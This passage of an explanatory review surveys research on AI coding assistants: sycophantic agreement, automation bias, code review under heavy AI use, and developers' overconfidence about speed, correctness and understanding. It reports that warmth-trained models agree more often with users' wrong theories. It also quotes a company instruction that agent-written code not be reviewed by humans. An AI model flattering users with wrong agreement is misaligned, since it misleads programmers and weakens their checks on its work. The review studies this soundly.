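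None of the test questions involved programming, and the rewriting left code blocks unchanged. Warmth training might change how a model talks about a bug more than how it fixes one. That would still be a problem in the order-page example, because the index was good code but the explanation was wrong.

### Why friendly models may agree more

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the trade-off, and in either case warmth and agreement could have a common cause. The first is that models learn from human writing, where warm wording and accommodating behaviour appear together because people who want to stay on good terms often soften unwelcome truths or avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns the wording may also learn the behaviour.

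The other possible reason is preference training, since raters may sometimes choose a kind answer over a correct one. A developer trying to increase either warmth or agreement could then increase both.

This would explain how a friendly assistant could give a programmer worse advice, and so mislead her more often, even if its tone had no effect on her. Changing the tone of a finished reply wouldn't help, because the mistaken diagnosis would still be in it.

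Warmth and agreement don't have to go together. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic as a company that builds models to keep a "warm relationship" with users, yet Claude models were among the least likely to agree wrongly in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. Those tests didn't measure warmth, so they only hint that other training methods can separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

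### What this means for programmers

There is little evidence so far that a human manner makes an assistant's agreement more persuasive. The best direct test found no such effect on people's beliefs, and greetings barely changed how much people relied on the assistant. There is better evidence that making a model warmer can make its answers worse. Both questions remain open for programmers, because there appears to be no experiment in which they debug with the same advice given in a warm voice and in an impersonal one.

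Studies of programmers have instead compared different kinds of partner. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) summarises two of them. Kuttal and colleagues (2021) compared human and digital programming partners on learning, cost, collaboration and communication. In the other study, students who programmed with an AI were more motivated, less anxious and more successful than students who worked alone, while those with a human partner had the strongest sense of collaboration.

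Neither comparison isolates the effect of sounding human, because an AI partner also differs from a human one in knowledge and speed. Comparing a chat assistant with code completion would have a similar problem, since only the chat user explains her theory in words and gets an explanation back.

Reactions to a friendly tone also seem to differ. Karakun says a "digital pat on the back" can be pleasant, but treats that pleasure as a reason to be wary and suggests telling the assistant not to give compliments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the withdrawn version of GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", although users had liked it in OpenAI's tests. A programmer who finds praise suspicious may check the advice more carefully. But suspicion may not reduce the AI's influence, since people in the labelling experiment who trusted the AI less were influenced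 just as much.

There is also a good case for a gentle manner. Karakun points out that programmers can show an assistant half-formed ideas and ask naive questions without eye-rolling, silent judgement or time pressure. Someone who would be embarrassed to ask a colleague what an index does can ask the assistant three times. Asking before she acts on a wrong idea may help her find the mistake earlier, provided the assistant corrects her.

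But much of this benefit comes from the assistant not being a person. She isn't afraid of its opinion because her question won't come up at her next performance review. A plain-toned assistant would be just as private and patient, although encouragement may still help a nervous beginner. An assistant could encourage her without endorsing her theory: "That's a reasonable place to start, but I'm not sure it's the database. Could you time the whole page first?"

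## How programmers check what the assistant gives them

A programmer who is sure of a wrong diagnosis can still find her mistake by checking. In the debugging experiment, running the program didn't help students much, but they had at most 15 minutes with each chatbot. Working programmers usually have longer, and they can also write tests or ask a colleague to read the code. Several studies look at how much programmers check AI output, but none varied how agreeable the assistant was, so they can't show whether agreement makes people check less.

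### When skipping a check makes sense

Psychologists began studying automation bias in the 1990s, mainly with pilots and the automated aids in their cockpits. Following a reliable aid without checking isn't always a mistake, though, because checking takes time. As a rough rule, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the assistant's work contains a mistake, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the time that would be lost later if the mistake were missed, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and catches every mistake, and a missed mistake wastes two hours. If the assistant is wrong one time in five, each check saves 24 minutes on average and is well worth making. If it's wrong one time in fifty, each check saves only 2.4 minutes on average, which is less than the ten minutes it takes.

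A good track record gives people a sensible reason to check less. But a programmer learns how often the assistant is wrong mainly from the mistakes she finds, so once she stops checking, the assistant seems to improve. Success on easy tasks is also weak evidence that the assistant can do hard ones. An assistant that has written forty correct queries for the online shop may still be unable to work out why a page is slow.

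Workload and accountability both affect whether checking is worthwhile. On a busy day, ten minutes of checking may displace work worth twenty minutes, so checking is worthwhile only if the assistant is wrong at least 17% of the time, up from 8% on a normal day. If colleagues will deal with three-quarters of the damage, a missed mistake takes only half an hour of the programmer's own time. On a normal day, checking is then worthwhile for her only if the assistant is wrong at least a third of the time, although the threshold for the team as a whole is still 8%.

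When the programmer with the slow order page timed only her query, d was close to zero, so the check was almost worthless however carefully she did it.

Developers describe similar pressures in interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in the summer of 2026. They asked about code review, in which a colleague inspects a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program.

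Reviewers used to decide how closely to read a change based partly on its author's seniority and track record. Some said this no longer works because they can't tell how much of the code the author has looked at. One now reviews every change as closely as they would an intern's. Another complained that responsibility had moved from authors to reviewers. In the survey, 42% of respondents felt pressure to speed up their reviews more often than before AI-assisted programming, and 13% felt it less often.

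### Understanding code or taking it on trust

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, a study from Saarland University, compares how programmers take in help from a human partner and from GitHub Copilot. The 19 participants were computer science students who worked as teaching assistants or sat on the student council. The researchers randomly assigned twelve to work in six pairs without AI and seven to work alone with Copilot. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a small password manager. Most of these functions read or changed a database.

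Copilot ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and only completed what the students typed. They had no convenient way to ask it a question.

The researchers recorded the pairs' conversations and asked the Copilot users to think aloud. They divided the recordings into episodes, each starting when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge. Some episodes ended in what the study calls assimilation, where the person understood the new knowledge and could perhaps put it in their own words. Others ended in trust, where the person accepted the help without fully understanding it. The study's example is "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." In the remaining episodes, people gave up, got sidetracked or decided that the question didn't matter.

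The pairs had 210 episodes, or 35 per session, and the Copilot users had 126, or 18 per session. Each pair contained two people, so the rates per person were almost equal (17.5 and 18 per session).

The study counts both assimilation and trust as successful transfer, and most episodes in both groups ended in one or the other. Its abstract describes the frequency of success as similar, but the share was about 12 percentage points higher with Copilot, partly because the pairs got sidetracked in an eighth of their episodes, which almost never happened with Copilot. The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot, while the share that ended in assimilation did not differ significantly.

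There is no good evidence that Copilot users understood less often, but they did take more on trust. The set-up may explain part of this difference. A student with a partner can ask why a line is there and will probably get an answer, while a student alone with a completion tool can only accept the line, reject it or work it out, and has little reason to say "I get it" aloud. By chance, the Copilot group also had more experience with Copilot, rating their experience 4.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 1.3 for the pairs. One person classified all the episodes, and four others checked a random sample.

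The study also doesn't report how often the code that students accepted without much scrutiny was wrong, so it doesn't show that they over-relied on that code.

The students sometimes learned something from Copilot. Most of them didn't know the database library and forgot to add a commit, the command that makes a change to the database permanent. Copilot often suggested one, and after seeing it in one function, students realised they needed it in every other function that changed the database. Copilot had added something missing from their code rather than echoing it, and they understood the addition well enough to use it elsewhere.

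### Counting biased actions

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* looks for poor judgement as it happens. Its 14 participants, seven students and seven professionals, worked on their own projects for an hour each, mostly with ChatGPT. The researchers assessed every action, such as reading a file or pasting in a suggestion.

The study describes its main result in two ways. According to the abstract, work with a language model accounted for 56.4% of the biased actions. In the introduction, 56.4% is the share of model-related actions that were biased. The counts in the results support the introduction (the row for other actions is a subtraction):

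| Actions | Number | Judged biased | Later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a language model | 808 | 456 (56.4%) | 238 (29.5%) |
| Other | 1,205 | 527 (43.7%) | 267 (22.2%) |
| All | 2,013 | 983 (48.8%) | 505 (25.1%) |

Model-related actions made up 456 of the 983 biased actions, which is 46.4%, so most biased actions didn't involve a model.

The researchers sorted the biases into 15 categories and observed 13 of them. When programmers worked with a model, the most common was "instant gratification" (taking a quick result despite likely trouble later), which appeared in 156 actions. "Suggester preference", which includes automation bias, appeared in 102, and "belief confirmation" in 77.

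One developer, P13, didn't want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages, so he asked ChatGPT for a complete solution in Python and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he had an error-free version, seven minutes later. Another developer, P12, got an error from ChatGPT's code for reading a file. She blamed the programming environment and kept copying the same block of code until she noticed that the file path was wrong.

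P12's mistake is easy to recognise because the real cause became known. P13's behaviour is harder to judge. He got a working version in seven minutes, and learning enough HTML to write it himself might have taken all afternoon. That was probably a sensible choice if the dashboard was a throwaway, but it may have caused problems for other people if they were going to maintain it. "Instant gratification" is by definition a bias that causes trouble later, and an hour of observation can't show whether his choice did.

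The label also barely predicts whether a developer would undo an action. When working with a model, developers undid 29.8% of the biased actions and, by subtraction, about 29.0% of the unbiased ones. "Fixation", or sticking to a first assumption as P12 did, was an exception, as developers undid 33 of 76 such actions. Undoing an action is also an imperfect sign of a mistake, because trying a suggestion and discarding it can be an easy way to check it, and a bad suggestion that the developer never notices stays in the code.

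A single mistake could also add several actions to the count. P1 pasted in styling code he wasn't sure about, broke his page and had to reverse a series of steps. The study's significance tests treat all 2,013 actions as independent, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

The difference was nearly as large when the researchers first labelled the actions with a set of categories from before language models. By those standards, 53.7% of the model-related actions and 42.7% of the others were biased. This check matters because the researchers designed the new categories for work with AI, which could inflate the difference. Thanking ChatGPT, for instance, counts as "humanization". The developers' decisions therefore probably did differ when they used a model, although the exact percentages depend heavily on the observers' judgement.

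In an earlier study that used the same method without language models, developers undid 53% of their actions, compared with 25% in the newer study. The developers in the newer study may have made fewer mistakes, or noticed fewer. The people and projects were also different, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

### What AI comments do to a reviewer's attention

In code review, a second person should catch what the author missed. Many companies now also have an AI system comment on each change, and reviewers often see its comments before they read the code. The comments may help reviewers find real faults, but may also distract them from faults the AI missed.

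Some experimental evidence supports this worry. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which AI help increased the number of minor problems reviewers reported but not the number of serious ones. They suggest that automated help can draw attention to the easier problems. Alternatively, the reviewers may have mostly passed on the AI's minor findings and looked for serious problems as carefully as before. In that case, the AI did little harm but also did little to help them find serious problems.

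In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% of the reviewers who answered a question about how they used AI comments said they used them to understand a change or decide where to look. 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant, and 4% said they mostly ignored them. Checking comments protects reviewers from false alarms, but they can still make errors of omission by missing faults that the AI didn't comment on.

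A reviewer of the order-page fix might also never see the loop that calls the delivery company, because review tools show mainly the lines that changed, and the fix adds an index without changing the loop. If an AI reviewer suggested a clearer name for the index, the programmer would rename it and the reviewer would approve the change, though the page would still take six seconds to load. To find the fault, somebody has to ask whether the change solves the problem.

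More reviewers now seem to ask whether a change addresses the right problem. Of the respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted programming, 56% said they now spend more effort checking this, and 15% disagreed. A larger majority, 71%, said their reviews had moved towards design and intent. Some interviewees explained that AI tools had taken over the hunt for small defects. Others said they had to work out what a change was for because its author hadn't made that clear.

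Developers mostly think AI review helps. In the survey, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. The survey recorded opinions and didn't count the faults that reviewers found or missed, so it can't confirm that quality improved.

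### Review load when agents write most of the code

A coding agent can produce a finished change in minutes, but a person still needs time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect at a mid-sized software company that put no limits on AI use. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, when developers mainly used Cursor and later Claude Code.

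By the end, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

Over the study period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

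The median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week. With twenty changes of 35 lines to read, the reviewer has 24 minutes for each, or about 41 seconds per line. With forty changes of 61 lines, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each, or about 12 seconds per line. The eight hours are invented, but Newman and colleagues report that their typical respondent spends six to ten hours a week on review. With less time per line, a reviewer is also less likely to find a fault, so even the checks that remain become less useful.

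A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. Better AI-written code or an earlier automated review could also leave less to comment on. He and colleagues had records of approvals and comments but not of what people read. Still, commented reviews stayed at about three a month while the number of changes doubled, which suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of effort and put less of it into each change.

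Developers' own accounts fit this explanation. Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers ran into various problems, and whether this happened more or less often than before AI-assisted programming:

| Problem | Happens at least about half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review is less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
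| The code is subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author can't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The change lacks evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacks necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Although review got worse in some respects, descriptions of code changes improved, and how often authors provided evidence of testing did not clearly change. But the agent that wrote the code can also write the description, so a good description doesn't show that the author understands either one. One interviewee recalled asking authors why they had done something a certain way and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that."

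An author may send code out unread, expecting a reviewer to check it, and the reviewer may approve it because the author seems happy with it and the tests seem to pass. One interviewee said that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described an AI-written fix that solved a mail problem but would have broken the way nearly everybody views their mail. The team noticed only after the code was merged.

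These answers come from the about 9% of invited people at one company who responded, and they rely on memories of what review was like before. Overworked reviewers may have been more willing to take part. The company records in He and colleagues' study don't have this weakness, and they also show larger changes and less commenting.

### When nobody reads every line

The company StrongDM tells its coding agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans," according to instructions quoted by Newman and colleagues. The Debian project and the security organisation OWASP instead require a person to review every change.

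Reading code has never caught every fault. For faults like the slow order page, a team that reads less code but measures more could end up safer, as long as its tests check for the original complaint rather than the programmer's theory about its cause.

Reading code is harder to replace as a way of learning how a program works. One interviewee was reluctant to hand code review over to an agent because they saw it as the main way of finding out what was happening in the product. Another said that with so many changes, people no longer had time to read and understand the code. Survey respondents were divided on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the codebase, with 43% saying it had and 38% disagreeing. But 62% said that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, while 19% disagreed.

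A reviewer who doesn't know the program can't easily doubt a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A colleague who had read the order page's code might remember that it calls the delivery company for every parcel, but if an agent wrote that code and no colleague has read it, nobody may know this.

### Whether the code gets worse

So far there is only weak evidence that less careful checking lets more mistakes through, though one would expect it to. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly while human review shrank. Programmers who submitted an AI-written change were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same part of the codebase.

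This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but both measures are coarse. Programmers can undo or fix a fault only after someone notices it, and they may never do either for a slow page or a confusing design. The researchers warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and the difficulty of maintaining code.

Less reassuringly, they also found that developers' output of bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they didn't have the company's records of reported bugs.

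*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence that AI-assisted code is maintainable. It tested whether other people would find such code harder to work with. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a Java web application, about half with AI assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned one of these solutions to each of the other 75 participants and asked them to extend it without AI.

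| Result of the second phase | Starting from AI-assisted code | Starting from other code |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Mean code quality score (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Mean rating of own productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

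Although the quality scores were similar, people who extended AI-assisted solutions were more likely to make a complicated function worse (55% compared with 31%), but also more likely to remove one (20% compared with 9%). The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, but completion time doesn't depend on that score.

The experiment took place in late 2024, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. Participants worked on one small feature rather than a large system that AI had been changing for months. Every solution had to pass acceptance tests before the next person received it, and the researchers had written those tests to match the feature's intended behaviour. A programmer who starts from a wrong diagnosis often has no such test, because to write one she would first have to know what she was wrong about.

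## Overconfidence about speed, correctness and understanding

The order page is still slow after the programmer adds the index, and she is wrong about the cause. She may nevertheless believe that the page is fixed, that she knows why it was slow and that the assistant saved her an hour. She could easily be right about the hour, because an assistant can write an index in seconds.

People can overestimate how much time AI saved them, how likely their code is to be correct or how well they understand it. Evidence for one of these errors isn't evidence for the others. For example, a developer may be right that AI saved them an hour but wrong to think they understand the code.

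### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known study of speed is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks were real work, such as fixing reported bugs, and took about two hours each.

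Before each task, developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. If they could, they were free to use any AI tool, or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

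They could tell roughly which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without), but they misjudged the effect of AI.

This mistake is easy to make. Each developer did about 15 tasks, each only once, so nobody could see how long the same task would have taken the other way. The developers recorded their own times, but a 19% difference is hard to spot among tasks that took anywhere from minutes to hours. They may have kept their initial belief because nothing clearly contradicted it.

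AI may also have made the work feel quicker. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, although the experiment didn't test this.

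Misjudging when AI would help probably made the slowdown worse. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so if they had known when it would help, they could have used it only then and lost little time. Becker and colleagues list over-optimism about AI as one of five likely causes of the slowdown. The others are the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output (developers accepted less than 44% of it) and the AI's failure to use unwritten knowledge about the projects.

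The programmer Simon Willison suspected that the developers hadn't yet learned to use the tools well, since 56% had never used Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier experiments had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than these developers. He also pointed out that heavy users may have become worse at programming without AI, so testing only them could show a larger benefit even if the AI was no better.

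The developers already held their belief when they made their forecasts, so an agreeable assistant can't have created it during the experiment. Experts who took no part in the tasks were even more optimistic, with economists predicting a time saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Praise from the assistant could have helped sustain the developers' belief, but the researchers didn't vary how agreeable the assistant was, and optimism without clear feedback seems enough to explain the belief.

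### Whether developers still misjudge their speed

The measured slowdown is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Experiment | Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
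|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | The original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the original 16 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, because the way people joined the experiment hid some of the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

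Among the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% of the time across all ten, but if the developer submits only the six, the experiment will show no saving. Developers who used agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

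A developer who believed in early 2025 that AI saved them 20% of their time was wrong, but the same belief could be about right today. If so, the tools would have improved enough to make the belief true, without developers becoming any better at judging how much time they save.

Programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up have risen too, however. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, which would be a time saving of 67%. That is far more than in the table, but the two can't be compared directly because the survey asked different people about different work.

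METR also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in value and speed can differ a lot. In METR's example, someone spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If they work at normal speed for the rest of the week, they are 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast overall. But they would never have built the website without AI, and it may not be worth much. So people can report their speed correctly and still give a misleading impression of what they gained.

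METR warns that survey answers like these "are not necessarily grounded in reality". Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated it. METR's own staff, who know the early-2025 results, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have corrected for a common error or overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the respondents may have had unusual views on AI.

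METR knows of only one study, the early-2025 one, that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Nobody can therefore say how far developers misjudge their speed with current tools. The problem probably hasn't gone away, because developers still don't see how long a task would have taken without AI.

Speed may even have become harder to judge, since AI saves time on some parts of the work and adds time to others. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of 28,945 developers by the software company JetBrains. Of those who use AI regularly, 76% said they code faster. But 58% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spend more time correcting or rewriting it. A developer could be right about each of these changes and still not know whether they finish earlier overall.

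AI-assisted programming can also create problems for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still gaining from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. A developer who correctly judges that AI has made her faster may therefore still be wrong about its effect on her team's speed.

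### Whether the code is correct

Two experiments from 2023 tested whether AI assistance leads people to write less secure code. Both used early models, so neither can show how secure today's AI-written code is. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of security-related programming tasks. Some could use an assistant based on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for code. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

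In this experiment, people who used the assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it. This combination matters more than either result alone, because without the added confidence they could have noticed the problems and checked more. The people who trusted the AI less wrote code with fewer security holes.

*Lost at C*, by Sandoval and colleagues, found a much smaller effect on the code. In the study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker in. Students with an AI code-completion tool produced at most 10% more critical security bugs than those without one. The two studies used different tasks and tools, so both results could be right. This result also doesn't contradict Perry and colleagues on confidence, since it measures bugs and not how secure the students thought their code was.

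Agreement from the assistant is an unlikely cause in either study. *Lost at C* used code completion, and Perry and colleagues' assistant turned written instructions into code, so neither tool was built to tell programmers that their approach was sensible. People may have felt safer just because the code looked professional or because they assumed the model knew more about security than they did.

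Better evidence on confidence comes from a study of logic problems rather than programming. The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which some 500 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from an American law-school entrance test. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises the study, they scored about 3 points higher than people normally do but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points, or 20 percentage points.

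A gap of this size shows that better results don't automatically bring better judgement. Knowing more about AI didn't help either. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that such knowledge may be very technical and of little use in working with an AI system. The gap doesn't prove that AI made people overconfident, because people often overestimate their scores without any help.

Fernandes and colleagues didn't vary how agreeable ChatGPT was. Their logic problems gave users less reason to state a personal theory than a bug would, though ChatGPT may sometimes have confirmed a wrong answer that a user proposed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* offers another explanation for overconfidence. People can normally judge their ability partly from what they produce, because a beginner's essay reads like a beginner's essay. With AI, a beginner can produce something that looks like an expert's work,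 so the result reveals much less about the person's own ability, even if the AI never agrees with anything.

If the same happens in programming, a novice who submits tidy, well-commented code would find it hard to tell from the code how much she could have written or corrected herself.

### How well programmers understand the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less when they use AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in a fellowship programme there. The 52 participants were mostly professional or freelance developers who used Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

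The researchers gave participants up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and randomly assigned half the participants a GPT-4o chat assistant. The assistant could see their code and write correct solutions to both tasks if asked. Afterwards, all participants took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, while the group without AI averaged 65% to 67%, depending on which published figure one uses. The gap was largest for questions about debugging. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. However, everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

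The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
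| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. Still, the table suggests that a programmer can use AI for most of the code and understand it well if she also asks the AI how the code works.

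The experiment shows that the AI group understood less than the other group, but it doesn't show overconfidence. The AI group also gave lower ratings of how much they had learned, so on average they seem to have noticed. To measure overconfidence, the researchers would have had to ask each participant to predict their quiz score, because a rating of learning from 1 to 7 can't be compared with a percentage of correct answers.

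There is also little reason to think agreement caused the lower scores. Shen and Tamkin didn't vary how much the assistant agreed, and they offer a simpler explanation, that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug. Agreement could have lowered scores among those who kept asking the assistant to check their code, the group that scored lowest. If it approved their code too readily, they would have had less reason to think about it. But the study doesn't report how often the assistant approved code that was wrong.

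Other research does suggest that people overestimate what they have learned with help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model and later did worse in an exam without it, but did not recognise the decline. It also cites evidence that learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test. This second effect isn't specific to AI and doesn't depend on anybody agreeing with the learner, since a person following a worked example can also overestimate their understanding.

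Programmers may also fail to notice how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read Java programs of about 30 to 70 lines, and could use Google's Gemini as a chat assistant for half of them. A small motor on the shoulder or arm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the students pressed a button each time. People respond more slowly when their minds are busy, so reaction time is a rough measure of mental effort.

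The students reacted 11.2% more slowly when they could use Gemini, even though the researchers excluded the periods when they were typing. They were still 6.9% slower in the quiz afterwards, without the AI. Yet they rated reading with and without Gemini as equally demanding. The paper's title slightly overstates this result, since reading with AI didn't feel easier.

This extra effort did not measurably improve the students' understanding. Quiz scores were high with and without AI, so the test may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. Some students said they had skimmed the code or read Gemini's explanation instead of the code. They checked the explanation against the code for longer programs but tended to accept it without checking for simpler ones, which is sensible if Gemini makes fewer mistakes on simpler programs.

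White and colleagues measured whether people misjudge their effort, not whether they overestimate their understanding. They didn't vary how much the assistant agreed with people, and the extra effort probably came from using a chat window as well as the code. The result is still relevant to speed, because programmers who don't feel the effort of managing an assistant may not count the time it takes either.

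### Why developers distrust AI but believe its answers

Developers don't seem to trust AI much, which looks like the opposite of overconfidence. In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, 33% trusted it and only 3% trusted it highly.

The newest survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), is less clear-cut. It collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that nearly half of the respondents trust AI when they can verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. When they evaluate AI's code or technical answers, 78.7% consider it important or very important that the AI names its sources.

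These figures come from different questions than the 2025 figures, so they don't show whether trust has risen. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, the respondents also aren't a random sample, because Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. People who like asking other programmers for help may be more sceptical of AI than those who have stopped doing so.

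Developers who don't fully trust AI-written code don't always check it. The software company Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. According to @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project. Many developers evidently use some AI-written code that they neither fully trust nor check, though they may still check whenever it matters. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has an interest in this result.

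This can be consistent, because survey respondents are judging AI in general, while a programmer at work has to judge one particular answer. She may know that the assistant is often wrong but see nothing wrong with this answer. In Sonar's survey, 61% said that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable.

Suppose an assistant gives a programmer 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She reads each one and rejects those that look wrong to her, which are 5 of the wrong answers and 2 of the right ones. Of the 93 she keeps, 15 are wrong, so her checking has reduced the share of wrong answers only from 20% to 16%. Yet she may feel almost certain of every answer she kept, because she read it and found no fault. She could still truthfully say in a survey that she doesn't trust AI, and give the seven rejected answers as evidence.

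Whether it is safer to trust AI only when one can verify its work depends on what counts as verifying. The programmer with the slow order page verified the assistant's work by timing only her query, so she could honestly have chosen the cautious answer in the survey.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels suggested that people may also be influenced by an assistant they don't trust. A programmer's general opinion of AI is therefore a poor guide to how they will react to a specific answer.

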